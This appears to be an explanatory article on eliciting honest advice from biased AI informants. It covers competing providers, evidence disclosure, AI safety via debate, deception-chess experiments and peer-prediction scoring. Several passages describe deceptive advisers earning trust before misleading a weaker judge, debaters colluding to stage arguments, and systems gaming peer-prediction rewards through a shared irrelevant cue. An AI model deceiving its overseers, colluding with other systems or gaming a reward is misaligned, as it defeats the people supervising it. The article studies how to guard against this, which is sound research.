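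The guarantee is therefore useful only if the decision matters more than the shared bias. If the better drug were worth 0.80 and the worse one nothing, a guarantee of 0.70 would be valuable, but a bonus of 0.1 would not have led either system to prefer the wrong drug.

### A principal who reasons imperfectly

A principal who always picks the option that seems best can switch drugs after a tiny change in belief. This is a problem for the proof if an aligned informant could teach the principal only roughly how good each drug is, because the principal's final choice might then depend on which informant made the switch.

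Collina and colleagues avoid this problem by having the principal follow two simple rules. In each round of conversation, the principal honestly reports how good each action currently seems. At the end, the principal chooses an action at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × its estimated utility), which economists call *quantal response*. With λ = 20 and estimates of 0.70 and 0.64, the doctor would pick the drug with the higher estimate about 77% of the time.

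The guarantee becomes *V* − 2ε − δ, where *V* is now defined for a principal who follows these rules and δ bounds how much the outcome depends on which informant switches. A higher λ makes the principal's choices less random, but it makes small errors in the estimates matter more, which raises δ. The randomness itself lowers the principal's expected utility by at most ln *n*/λ when there are *n* actions, or 0.035 for two drugs and a λ of 20.

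To show that conversation makes the estimates accurate, Collina and colleagues assume that the principal's information and the informants' are *substitutes*, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The assumption is plausible if the doctor and Alder have both seen imperfect measurements of the same thing. It fails if the doctor knows the patient's genotype and Alder knows which genotypes respond to drug A, because neither fact is much use alone.

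Even with substitutes, the proof guarantees little for conversations of realistic length. Its formulas require about 600 billion billion rounds to bring the estimates of two drugs within 0.01 of the truth with 99% probability. That is a worst-case figure, and real conversations might settle much sooner, but the theorem does not show that they would.

### A principal who picks one provider

A hospital might test several systems and then sign a contract with only one. Collina and colleagues show that the *V* − 2ε guarantee also holds in this case, with fewer assumptions. The hospital chooses the system that would give it the highest expected utility if used alone. If the best system on offer gave the hospital less than the guarantee, any provider could win the contract by switching to the aligned policy. The outcome would be the same whichever provider switched, because the hospital would use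 only that provider's system. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

Providers in this model gain nothing from the contract itself and care only about what the hospital does, even when it uses a rival's system. Birch's maker would offer an honest system because it prefers honest prescriptions to those a slanted Alder would produce.

In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) had also found that competition can force full disclosure when a principal hears only one chosen informant. Their result relies on two assumptions that Collina and colleagues do not need: each informant has some chance of being perfectly aligned, and the informants are unsure of one another's goals.

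### Testing whether a good mix exists

Collina and colleagues looked for good mixes in three sets of data. For the first, they took the user's utility to be GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of 1,000 ethical scenarios from a collection called ETHICS. The prompt for these ratings described an ordinary person with common sense, and they reworded it to make 100 imperfect copies of the user. For the second, the user's utility was the average rating that people gave each film on MovieLens, a recommendation site, and the informants were 100 versions of a prompt describing a typical viewer.

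The researchers fitted the weights on some items and measured the error on the rest. The best mix had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single informant's on ETHICS and about 71% lower on MovieLens. Allowing the weights to add up to something other than 1 increased the MovieLens reduction to 75%. Because these errors are squared, the typical error fell by less, roughly 31% on ETHICS and 46% to 50% on MovieLens. The results were similar when the informants had distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

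The third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers that people and nine language models gave to American opinion surveys. Each user was one real respondent, and 50 respondents were sampled for each of four groups of survey questions. In all four groups, the best mix of models consistently came closer to the respondent's answers than the best single model did, and it generally improved as models were added.

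These tests support the idea that a mix can be closer to a user than any one model. They do not establish a value of ε, because they measured average errors and ε is the largest error over all actions and states. They also use a model's ratings or opinions as its utility, although the theorem concerns what providers want users to do. For example, a model that rates films like a typical viewer may still belong to a company that wants to promote its own films.

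A simple average did poorly in the first two tests, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single informant. Collina and colleagues conclude that the choice of weights matters. The result also counts against one of their reasons for expecting a good mix, namely that developers aim at the user's goals and miss in random directions. If 100 informants erred independently, with no common tendency, the squared error of their average would be about a hundredth of a typical informant's. Here the informants were one model given different prompts, so shared errors are unsurprising.

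The researchers also simulated up to five or six informants competing to be chosen by a single user. In one simulation, the utilities came from MovieLens. The user had the tastes of viewers overall, and each informant had the tastes of one genre's fans. Romance fans, for instance, preferred *American Beauty* to *Forrest Gump*, while viewers overall preferred *Forrest Gump*. Each informant began with the policy that would be best for it if it had no rivals. The informants then took turns switching policies until none could gain by switching again.

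In every simulation, the user did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. Some cases with a nonzero ε matched the guarantee exactly, so no general theorem could give a stronger one. Adding a second informant often produced a large gain. Part of this improvement was built in, because an informant the user had not chosen could gain only by offering the user something better, so the user's utility could never fall along the way. The size of the increase is therefore the informative result, and it was larger when ε was small. In the conference version of the paper, Collina and colleagues add that competition does not always help when no good mix exists.

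### One policy for everyone or one for each user

A real provider serves many users who want different things. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) find that competition's ability to serve all of them depends on whether providers can treat users differently. A chatbot with user accounts and memory can follow a separate policy for each user, while a model that anyone can download follows the same policy for everyone.

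In their example, the users are two hospitals, North and South. Each has to choose among many treatments, only one of which works. Guessing would almost certainly fail, so a hospital that learns nothing does best by not treating. The informants, Alder and Birch, both know which treatment works. Alder gets a utility of 1/3 if North chooses correctly and 2/3 if South does not treat. Birch's goals are the reverse.

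If each system must tell both hospitals the same thing, each provider gets 2/3 when both stay silent. Revealing the answer would gain Alder 1/3 for North but lose it 2/3 for South, and Birch faces the same problem. Both therefore stay silent in equilibrium, and neither hospital learns anything. With separate policies, Alder can tell North the answer without telling South, and Birch can tell South. Both hospitals then learn the truth, and each provider gets 1/3, less than if both had stayed silent.

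Collina and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Each provider's utility must be roughly a sum of parts, one for each user's action, and each user's utility must be close to a weighted mix of the parts that concern that user. Under these conditions, if policies are personal, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with an aligned provider. Competition is necessary because a single provider could use private channels to exploit each user separately.

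A shared policy works under the stronger condition that each provider's own utility is close to a weighted mix of the users' utilities, so that no provider wants any user to do badly. The hospital example violates this condition. If providers can also reveal everything they know, each user loses at most 2ε/λ, where λ is now the largest weight that any provider gives that user.

The researchers tested both conditions on OpinionQA, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The fitting error was 30% to 40% larger for the stronger condition. A bigger problem was that individual models gave some groups very little weight. When users were divided by political ideology and there was only one model, 1/λ for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 to over 10,000. Even at 7, an ε of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two models lowered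 1/λ by orders of magnitude.

Under a shared policy, a new user can also make an existing user worse off. In another of their examples, a provider tells its only user the truth, which gives the user a utility of 1. When a second user arrives whom the provider would rather keep uninformed, the provider stops revealing anything, and the first user's utility falls to 2/3. With personal policies, the first user would have kept their guarantee.

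### What the principal and the providers must know

All of these guarantees assume that the principal knows each informant's policy. Collina and colleagues suggest that users learn it indirectly, from which product they are using and how it has answered before. That may be reasonable for a stable, widely used model, but providers can change a hidden system prompt overnight. A policy that varies by user is harder to learn, because a hospital's evaluators may see different answers from those the doctor sees.

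Even a little doubt about whether an informant will follow its policy can change the outcome. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies an informant that follows its announced policy only with some probability and otherwise sends whatever message suits those in charge. Suppose the prosecutor secretly replaces 10% of test results with incriminating ones. The test would incriminate all 30 guilty defendants and 34 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who knew the replacement rate would put an incriminated defendant's chance of guilt at 30/64, or 47%, and acquit everyone. The prosecutor could still persuade the judge by choosing a more accurate test, but if more than three in seven results were replaced, no test would be accurate enough.

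Collina and colleagues also acknowledge that their model suits systems that do not change between conversations. If AI agents increasingly remember and adapt, they may no longer be committed to a fixed policy, and cheap talk may describe them better.

The parties must also agree on how common each state is. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, the true share of guilty defendants could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. A mistaken prior can hurt the principal as well. If the judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty when only 20% are, and the prosecutor uses the original test, the judge would convict after every incriminating result and be right in about 66% of cases. Acquitting everyone would be right in 80%.

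The principal must then question the models optimally and draw the right conclusions, and each provider must find its best policy given what the others do. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof by Hossain and colleagues that finding even one informant's best policy can be computationally intractable. Providers could still approach an equilibrium by trial and error, as in the simulations, but those had only a few states and actions.

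If providers ignore one another, a good mix of goals may not help at all. Collina and colleagues show this with another courtroom example, in which two thirds of defendants are guilty and the lawyers' utilities add up exactly to the judge's. Each lawyer chooses an investigation as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence chooses a test that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. A cleared defendant is therefore equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and in this example the judge acquits. After hearing both sides, the judge is right two thirds of the time, the same as if the judge had convicted everyone. Two drug makers that had never considered each other's systems could leave the doctor in the same position.

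The theorem also assumes that providers act separately, so it does not cover coalitions. It does not guarantee that users will learn information that only one provider has. If only Alder has the results of an unpublished trial, Birch cannot win the doctor over by revealing them. Collina and colleagues therefore compare each user's outcome under personal policies with what an aligned provider could achieve using only information that all the relevant providers have. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) studies informants who each observe a different part of the state, which may be closer to how companies with private data compete.

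### A bias that every informant shares

The most doubtful assumption may be that the informants' biases cancel. Collina and colleagues calculate how many models would be enough if each model's goals differed from the user's by independent random errors that average to zero. With two drugs and two states, about 1,000 models would be enough to bring ε down to 0.05 with 95% probability. Well-chosen weights might achieve this with fewer models. But models that share so many mistakes may not have independent goals either.

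Adding more models does not reduce ε if they are all biased in the same direction. Commercial rivalry offers some protection, since the coding models that favoured their own providers' services were biased in different directions. But a preference for familiar drug brands, which five models shared in the study that Wanjek reported, would not cancel out.

Rival informants' biases can also fail to cancel out. Suppose the doctor could prescribe a cheap generic as well as A or B, and only Alder and Birch are available, each with a bonus of 0.1 for its sponsor's drug. Their average has a bonus of 0.05 for either brand and none for the generic, so ε is 0.025 and the doctor could lose up to 0.05. Adding an insurer's system with a bonus of 0.1 for the generic would bring ε back to zero, as would adding Cedar if it really had no bias. Adding a hundred more systems from the makers of A and B would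 not change ε.

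## Informants who argue against each other

The doctor can also ask Alder and Birch for evidence that anyone can check, and let each respond to the other.

### What silence reveals

Verifiable evidence is a report that an informant can withhold but not fake. Vaccari studies penalties for lying, and verifiable evidence is the extreme case, where the penalty is so high that nobody sends a false report.

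Suppose the maker of drug A has run a trial that scored the drug's benefit from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Alder can show the doctor the result or say nothing, and it chooses whichever makes drug A look better. If the doctor draws no conclusion from silence and assumes the average score of 50, Alder will show scores above 50 and hide the rest. A doctor who notices this will instead assume 25, the average of the hidden scores. Alder then does better by showing any score above 25, which lowers the average hidden score to 12.5, and so on. The process stops only when the doctor takes silence to mean a score of 0 and Alder shows every result.

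Economists call this *unravelling*. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits it to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published it in 1981 for the case where an informant can prove any true claim. The doctor doesn't need a second informant, however large Alder's bias is.

The argument fails if Alder might really have nothing to show, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the maker never ran the trial, and Alder cannot prove this. In equilibrium, Alder hides every score below 33, and so shows the doctor nothing half the time. In half of those cases there was no trial and the expected score is 50, while in the rest Alder is hiding scores that average 17. The doctor's best estimate after silence is therefore 33, so Alder gains nothing by showing a lower score. A hospital could make ignorance a less believable excuse by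 checking a public registry of trials, or by logging which documents Alder retrieved.

People are often too trusting for unravelling to work. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in which senders showed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information. A doctor would rarely get such feedback, because a trial that Alder hides may never come to light.

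### When each fact helps someone

An opposed informant can make up for a principal's lack of suspicion. Suppose Alder and Birch can both show the doctor any of the same ten trials, of which six favour drug A and four favour drug B. The doctor takes each trial at face value and never wonders what is missing. Alder alone would show only the six trials that favour A, but Birch would add the other four. The doctor sees all ten because every trial helps one of the two sponsors.

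*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) is the classic study of such cases. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, Milgrom and Roberts pointed out that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in every possible state, some informant wants the truth known. Cheap talk never guarantees full revelation, because babbling is always an equilibrium too.

The condition can fail even between rivals. A trial showing that both drugs damage the kidneys would hurt both sponsors, so neither system would mention it.

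It can also fail if each company has evidence only about its own product. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drugs, each of which has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients take whichever drug looks better, and the other half take a drug only if it will probably work well. Each company can reveal which patients its drug suits. If neither does, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival to 40%, because many of the patients its drug doesn't suit take the rival's instead. If both do, each sells to 34%.

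Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. If the two companies set their policies jointly, they would reveal everything. Competition would work much better if each company could also test the other's drug, because each would reveal which patients its rival's drug does not suit.

Disclosure can also be expensive. A company may have to pay lawyers to prepare documents, or reveal secrets to its competitors. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that in such cases, adding a second informant can make the first disclose less, even if their interests are opposed.

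Suppose Alder has evidence that puts the chance that A is better at 70%, and the doctor would put it at 50% if Alder stayed silent. Disclosure would raise the doctor's belief by 20 percentage points. If it costs Alder's sponsor as much as a 15-point drop in that belief, Alder discloses. Now add Birch, which has an even chance of holding proof of which drug is better and shows it only if it favours B. When Birch shows nothing, the doctor becomes more confident in A. Given Alder's evidence, the doctor's belief would now average about 57% if Alder stayed silent, and still 70% if it disclosed. Disclosure gains only 13 points, so Alder stays silent. (This holds fixed how the doctor interprets Alder's silence, which would also change in equilibrium.)

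The principal gains Birch's evidence but loses some of Alder's, and Kartik and colleagues show that the principal can end up worse off overall. The effect reverses when concealing evidence, rather than disclosing it, costs money. Each new informant then makes the others disclose more, and the principal always benefits. As an example of such a cost, Kartik and colleagues give the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for not reporting death and injury claims. A hospital that consults rival systems should therefore make evidence easy to submit and penalise sponsors for leaving it out.

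### Advocates and neutral investigators

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to hire two partisans rather than one neutral investigator when someone must find evidence before disclosing it. In its model, the principal cannot see how much effort goes into searching and can base payment only on the final decision. Two advocates with opposed interests then either produce more information than one unbiased agent or cost less to employ.

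Suppose a hospital uses an older drug. It will switch to drug A if it sees good evidence for A and none for B, and to drug B in the opposite case. Otherwise it will keep the older drug. Searching for evidence on one side costs 1 unit and succeeds half the time.

If the hospital pays a single investigator whenever it switches drugs, an investigator that searches one side has a 50% chance of being paid. Searching both sides costs twice as much, but the chance of finding evidence on exactly one side is still 50%, so the investigator has no reason to search both. If it did find evidence on both sides, it would gain by hiding the evidence for one of them. Paying for a decision to keep the older drug would not help, because an investigator that did nothing would earn that payment every time.

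Now suppose the hospital pays one advocate if it switches to A and another if it switches to B. An advocate that doesn't search has no chance of being paid. If both search, each has a 25% chance of finding evidence while its opponent finds none. A fee slightly above 4 units therefore makes searching worthwhile for both. Each advocate may hide evidence that hurts its own side, but the other is looking for the same evidence.

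Gentzkow and Kamenica also describe a 1998 result by Hyun Song Shin. The principal always learns more from two opposed advocates, each with an independent piece of verifiable evidence, than from seeing a single piece directly. This comparison favours the advocates, since they have two pieces of evidence between them. Kartik and colleagues caution that disclosure costs weaken such arguments for adversarial procedures.

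Dewatripont and Tirole's argument may be weaker for AI systems than for people. A hospital could count the documents that an AI investigator opened on each side, or reward the investigator for each relevant trial it found. If the hospital can observe the search, it no longer has to base the reward on the decision, and a neutral system might search for evidence on both sides as thoroughly as two advocates would.

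### How AI debate works

The doctor may be unable to judge the evidence even after seeing all of it. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too difficult for people to judge alone.

Two models defend opposite answers to a question and take turns making short statements. Each attacks the weakest claim in the other's case, so the argument narrows to a point simple enough for the judge to assess. The judge, who knows less than either model, then picks a winner. During training, the winner earns a reward, so the models learn whatever style of argument wins most often. Proponents hope this is honest argument.

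Suppose Alder claims that the 1,024 pages of a trial's records contain 310 cases of kidney damage, and Birch disputes this. The doctor has time to read only one page. Alder must give a count for each half of the records, and the two counts must add up to 310. If 310 is wrong, at least one of the smaller counts is wrong too. Birch chooses which half to dispute, Alder divides that half's count in the same way, and they repeat this until, after ten rounds, one page is left for the doctor to read. If Alder's total was false, Birch can always lead the doctor to a page where Alder's count is wrong. If the total was true and Alder counted honestly at every step, Alder's count will be right for any page Birch chooses.

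The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In this example, a false total forces Alder to give another false count in every round, while Birch only has to point out each one. Irving and colleagues proved that with two perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. With help from just one model, the same judge can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

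Real disputes may not narrow to a question that is easy to settle. The argument about the two drugs might end in the question of whether this patient resembles the patients in a trial, and the doctor could get that wrong too. The debaters must also actually be trying to beat each other, since two cooperating models could stage an argument.

### Arguments too long to check

Birch won the dispute over the trial records because it could identify which counts were wrong. Suppose instead that Alder argues for drug A in 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Birch may have strong evidence that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false step. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. If it picks any other step, the doctor will find that step sound and side with Alder. The doctor can't simply reject long arguments, because a correct one would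 look the same. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

A related weakness of the original theory was that the honest debater might need an enormous amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and the dishonest debater gains no advantage from exponential computation. For a problem with 100 parts, polynomial might mean 100², or 10,000 steps, while exponential might mean 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. These designs help an honest debater that can efficiently show it is right, but not one that cannot find the flaw in its opponent's argument.

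The same three researchers addressed that difficulty in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator never has to identify the false step. If Birch gives each of Alder's 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being true, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 37%. Alder has to show that Birch's estimates are too low.

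The guarantee requires the conclusion to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates do not change it much. Alder's chain of 1,000 steps is not stable, because raising the estimate for each step from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the chance that every step is true from 37% to 90%. It is hard to see how any debater could reliably tell two such close estimates apart. The method looks more promising for a conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence, none of them decisive.

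### The first experiments

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were picked at random, and 88.9% when two debating programs chose them.

Later tests with language often used long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer questions about such stories. Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). After debates between language models, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

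The debaters in that study could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judge received verifiable evidence as well as arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate helps less when the judge can read the passage. This suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence for the judge rather than from better scrutiny of the arguments.

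Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Debate had a smaller advantage on these tasks.

### A critic for a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can already see everything. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. The same model played a critic, which stated whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. Earlier studies had often made models defend answers they would not have chosen, which made consultancy look worse than it might be. Here the critic was free to agree with the proposer.

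The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model works out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. A computer can check the answers to both, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong. They measured the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. If 70% of the answers were correct, a judge that approved everything would be right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 41%.

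| Debater and judge | Problems each solved alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | How often the judge did its own check, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
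| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% and 53% |

The last column comes from a review of judges' written reasoning in cases where they reached the right verdict. For code, the researchers reviewed only a sample.

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. They approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected correct answers about as often as before. The changes for the other two judges were small enough to be due to chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, mainly because that prompt improved the judge's results without a critic.

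Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairs that showed no benefit. The critics were about as accurate as their judges, and the judges did less checking of their own once a critic joined in and tended to summarise its objection as if it were testimony. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more. The researchers tested only five pairs, so they treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

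The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the benefit. In the three pairs where debate helped, removing the later rebuttals left the verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases. The researchers therefore suggest asking for one independent critique instead of a full debate when judging a single answer. This result doesn't fit well with the original idea of an argument that narrows round by round. There may have been little left to narrow, because a single counterexample can refute a program or a puzzle solution. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the experiment did not test.

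The three judges that benefited ended up within 3 points of their critics' own scores. A principal could therefore have done about as well by accepting the critic's verdict without a judge. That would be safe only because the critic had no reason to mislead anyone. Birch, by contrast, might object to every recommendation of drug A, and the doctor would have to tell the good objections from the bad ones. The experiment shows how debate can catch honest mistakes, but it provides little evidence about biased informants.

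The gap in ability between judge and debaters matters too. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied four games in which weaker models supervise stronger ones. They rated the models on an Elo scale like the one used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. With a 400-point gap, supervision succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate game and less than 14% of the time in the others. Success rates fell in all four games as the supervised model grew stronger.

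### Deception chess

In 2023, volunteers tried a human version of the problem in a game they called deception chess. A weak player faced a computer opponent and got advice from three much stronger players. One adviser wanted the player to win, and the other two were secretly trying to make the player lose. They discussed the moves in a shared chat, and the player made the final choice. The volunteers wanted to know whether people could get useful help from AI systems more capable than themselves when some of those systems were deceptive.

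In the first game, the player's rating was equivalent to roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers' ratings went up to about 1,600. The organiser, who also played the honest adviser, estimated the computer's rating at 1,200 to 1,300. The player won without working out whom to trust, and at the end thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

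The liars mostly suggested good moves in the first half of the game to earn trust. When the honest adviser mistakenly recommended an aggressive queen move, one of the liars called it a probable plot and persuaded the player to make a better move. Later, the honest adviser suggested a pawn sacrifice that would have simplified the game, but everyone else found it too suspicious. The computer also made several errors that helped the player.

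The other liar kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was terrible. This adviser later explained that backing down would have looked suspicious, because an honest adviser would not let likely liars talk them out of a good move.

The player in the second game was new to chess. The advisers had ratings of about 1,900 on Chess.com, and the computer's listed rating was 1,400, which the organiser thought somewhat inflated. This time the player lost. With time running out, a liar suggested capturing a rook with a knight, which left the player's queen undefended. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder, but the player made the move immediately. The player said afterwards that they were sure this adviser was lying, but they had not realised there were two liars. They had also misread chess notation and made at least one move that nobody had recommended.

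The organiser worried that the liars seemed to have a greater advantage when the skill gap was wider. A beginner could not follow discussion more than one or two moves ahead, so the advisers argued from general principles, and the honest one found it harder to justify their suggestions. One commenter argued that AI debate is not a good safety method because both sides can always appeal to general rules, while the right choice depends on details that the weaker party can't follow.

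Others blamed the loss on the short time limit and the confusion about notation. They argued that a beginner who misreads the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. Another commenter replied that the test should measure such confusion, because people who rely on AI advice will also misunderstand basic things, and good advisers need to anticipate this.

The two games cannot settle the dispute, and the organiser never ran a third. The games differed in the player, the advisers, the opponent and how well the player understood the rules. If the skill gap had no effect and every game was an even contest, a win followed by a loss would still happen one time in four. The organiser also ran no comparison games with only honest advisers or with no advisers, so it is unclear how much harm the lies did.

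Commenters had several ideas for better tests. One was to have the advisers argue about a single position where strong players agree on the best move. This would be faster, and the player could not identify the liars from how their earlier advice had turned out. Another was to let the advisers use a chess program, which might help the honest one most, because detailed lies are harder to invent and easier to catch. A later commenter suggested giving all five roles to language models with access to chess programs of different strengths. This would allow enough games to measure the effect of the skill gap.

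## Rewarding informants for answers that predict other answers

A critic is useful only to someone who can check its objections. A hospital may be unable to check anything, because the medicine is too difficult or the outcome will take years to appear. It may still want to reward Alder, Birch and Cedar for honest answers. It could pay their providers more, keep the systems that score highest, or use the reward to train a model. *Peer prediction* lets the hospital do this without knowing the correct answers, by scoring each informant on how much its answer improves the forecast of another informant's answer.

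### Why paying for agreement fails

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; final version 2005) for people who rate products, papers or proposals. Paying raters for agreeing with each other would be simpler, but their example shows that this can reward false reports. Half of all products are good and half are poor. A buyer has an 85% chance of a good experience with a good product and a 45% chance with a poor one. After a bad experience, a buyer should suspect that the product is poor, but the chance that the next buyer has a good experience is still 54%. A buyer paid only for matching the next report should therefore report a good experience instead of the bad one.

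Miller and colleagues instead turn each report into a forecast. If the buyer reports a bad experience, the forecast gives a 54% chance that the next report will be good, compared with 71% if the buyer reports a good experience. The buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever the next buyer reports. This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that people do best on average when the forecast matches what they believe. After a bad experience, an honest report scores −0.69 on average and a false one −0.76. The buyer doesn't need to do these calculations but must trust whoever does them.

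### The score for two drug advisers

Suppose again that either drug is equally likely to be better, and that Alder and Birch are each right 80% of the time and err independently. They agree when both are right (64% of cases) or both are wrong (4%), so 68% of the time. Before seeing Alder's answer, a forecaster gives each possible answer from Birch a probability of 50%. Afterwards, the forecaster gives 68% to the answer that matches Alder's and 32% to the other. Alder's score is

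ln P(Birch's answer, given Alder's answer) − ln P(Birch's answer)

This is ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.307 if the answers match and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.446 if they don't. Alder cannot change the second term, so it does not affect Alder's incentives. It makes the score zero for an answer that leaves the forecast unchanged.

| What the informants do | How often they match | Alder's average score |
|---|---|---|
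| Both report honestly | 68% | 0.066 |
| Alder guesses, Birch is honest | 50% | −0.069 |
| Alder reports the opposite of its view, Birch is honest | 32% | −0.205 |
| Both report the opposite of their views | 68% | 0.066 |
| Both follow an irrelevant shared cue | 100% | 0.307 |

These scores assume that the forecaster keeps using 68%. A guess loses points because the forecaster mistakes it for evidence. If the forecaster knew that Alder was guessing, the forecast would stay at 50% and Alder would score zero.

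The last row shows the method's main weakness. If both systems recommend A when the patient's record number is even and B when it is odd, and the forecaster doesn't know this, the systems earn more than four times as much as honest ones. The problem may get worse with experience, because a forecaster who noticed that the two always match, but not why, would raise the forecast to 100%, and each match would then earn ln 2, or 0.69.

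Miller and colleagues suggest using larger rewards to outweigh a conflict of interest. If Alder's evidence favours B, recommending A instead lowers its expected score by 0.27. If its sponsor gains $100 from a false recommendation, the hospital would have to pay about $370 per point to offset this. But at that price, the two systems could gain about $90 per case by switching from honest answers to the shared cue.

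Alder can also score higher by being dishonest if it knows more than the forecaster about what Birch will say. Suppose Alder's evidence favours A, but Alder can tell that Birch has a 70% chance of recommending B. Honestly recommending A would then score −0.22 on average, while recommending B would score 0.08. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on a review panel, where an economist might guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. They suggest asking for each kind of judgement separately, so that raters have no relevant information left to hold back. That may be hard with language models, whose answers are often easy for other models to predict.

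### The Bayesian truth serum

The hospital has to know the probabilities in advance to calculate these scores. In 2004 Drazen Prelec removed this requirement with the *Bayesian truth serum*, which asks each informant for an answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer. One part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The other rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

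ln(share of informants who gave this answer / average predicted share)

In a large group of independent systems that are each right 80% of the time, a system that favours B expects 68% of the others to agree, while one that favours A expects 32% to recommend B. If B is better, 80% of the group recommends it, but the average prediction, calculated as a geometric mean, is 58%. A system that favours B therefore expects B to be surprisingly common. It scores 0.13 on average for recommending B and −0.43 for recommending A. If every system gives the same answer and predicts that they all will, they all score zero.

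MIT's page *bayesian truth serum* lists uses of the method in medical diagnosis, chess, forecasting and judging art. With a related rule from Prelec and colleagues, the principal chooses the answer that is more popular than the group predicted, even if it is not the most popular. If 60% of systems recommend A and 40% recommend B, but the group predicted 75% for A, the rule picks B. This can correct a majority that is wrong for a familiar reason, provided the better-informed minority knows how the majority will answer.

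### Source, target and expert

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to the long written answers of language models. Each round of its algorithm has three roles. The *source* is the informant whose answer receives a score. The *target* is another informant that answered the same question. The *expert* is a separate model that predicts the target's answer. Despite its name, the expert may have much less knowledge than the other two.

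The expert's prompt starts with three earlier questions and the answers that the source and target gave, which show how the two tend to answer. The new question and the source's answer follow. The algorithm calculates the probability that the expert assigns to the exact text of the target's answer, then repeats the calculation with the source's answers left out of the prompt. The source's score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, as in the example. Every pair of informants takes a turn as source and target, with every expert.

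An informant earns nothing when its answer is the target, but no informant knows which role its answer will have, so each has a reason to answer well. The algorithm can also score the experts for accurate forecasts, but Qiu and colleagues did not use those scores in their experiments.

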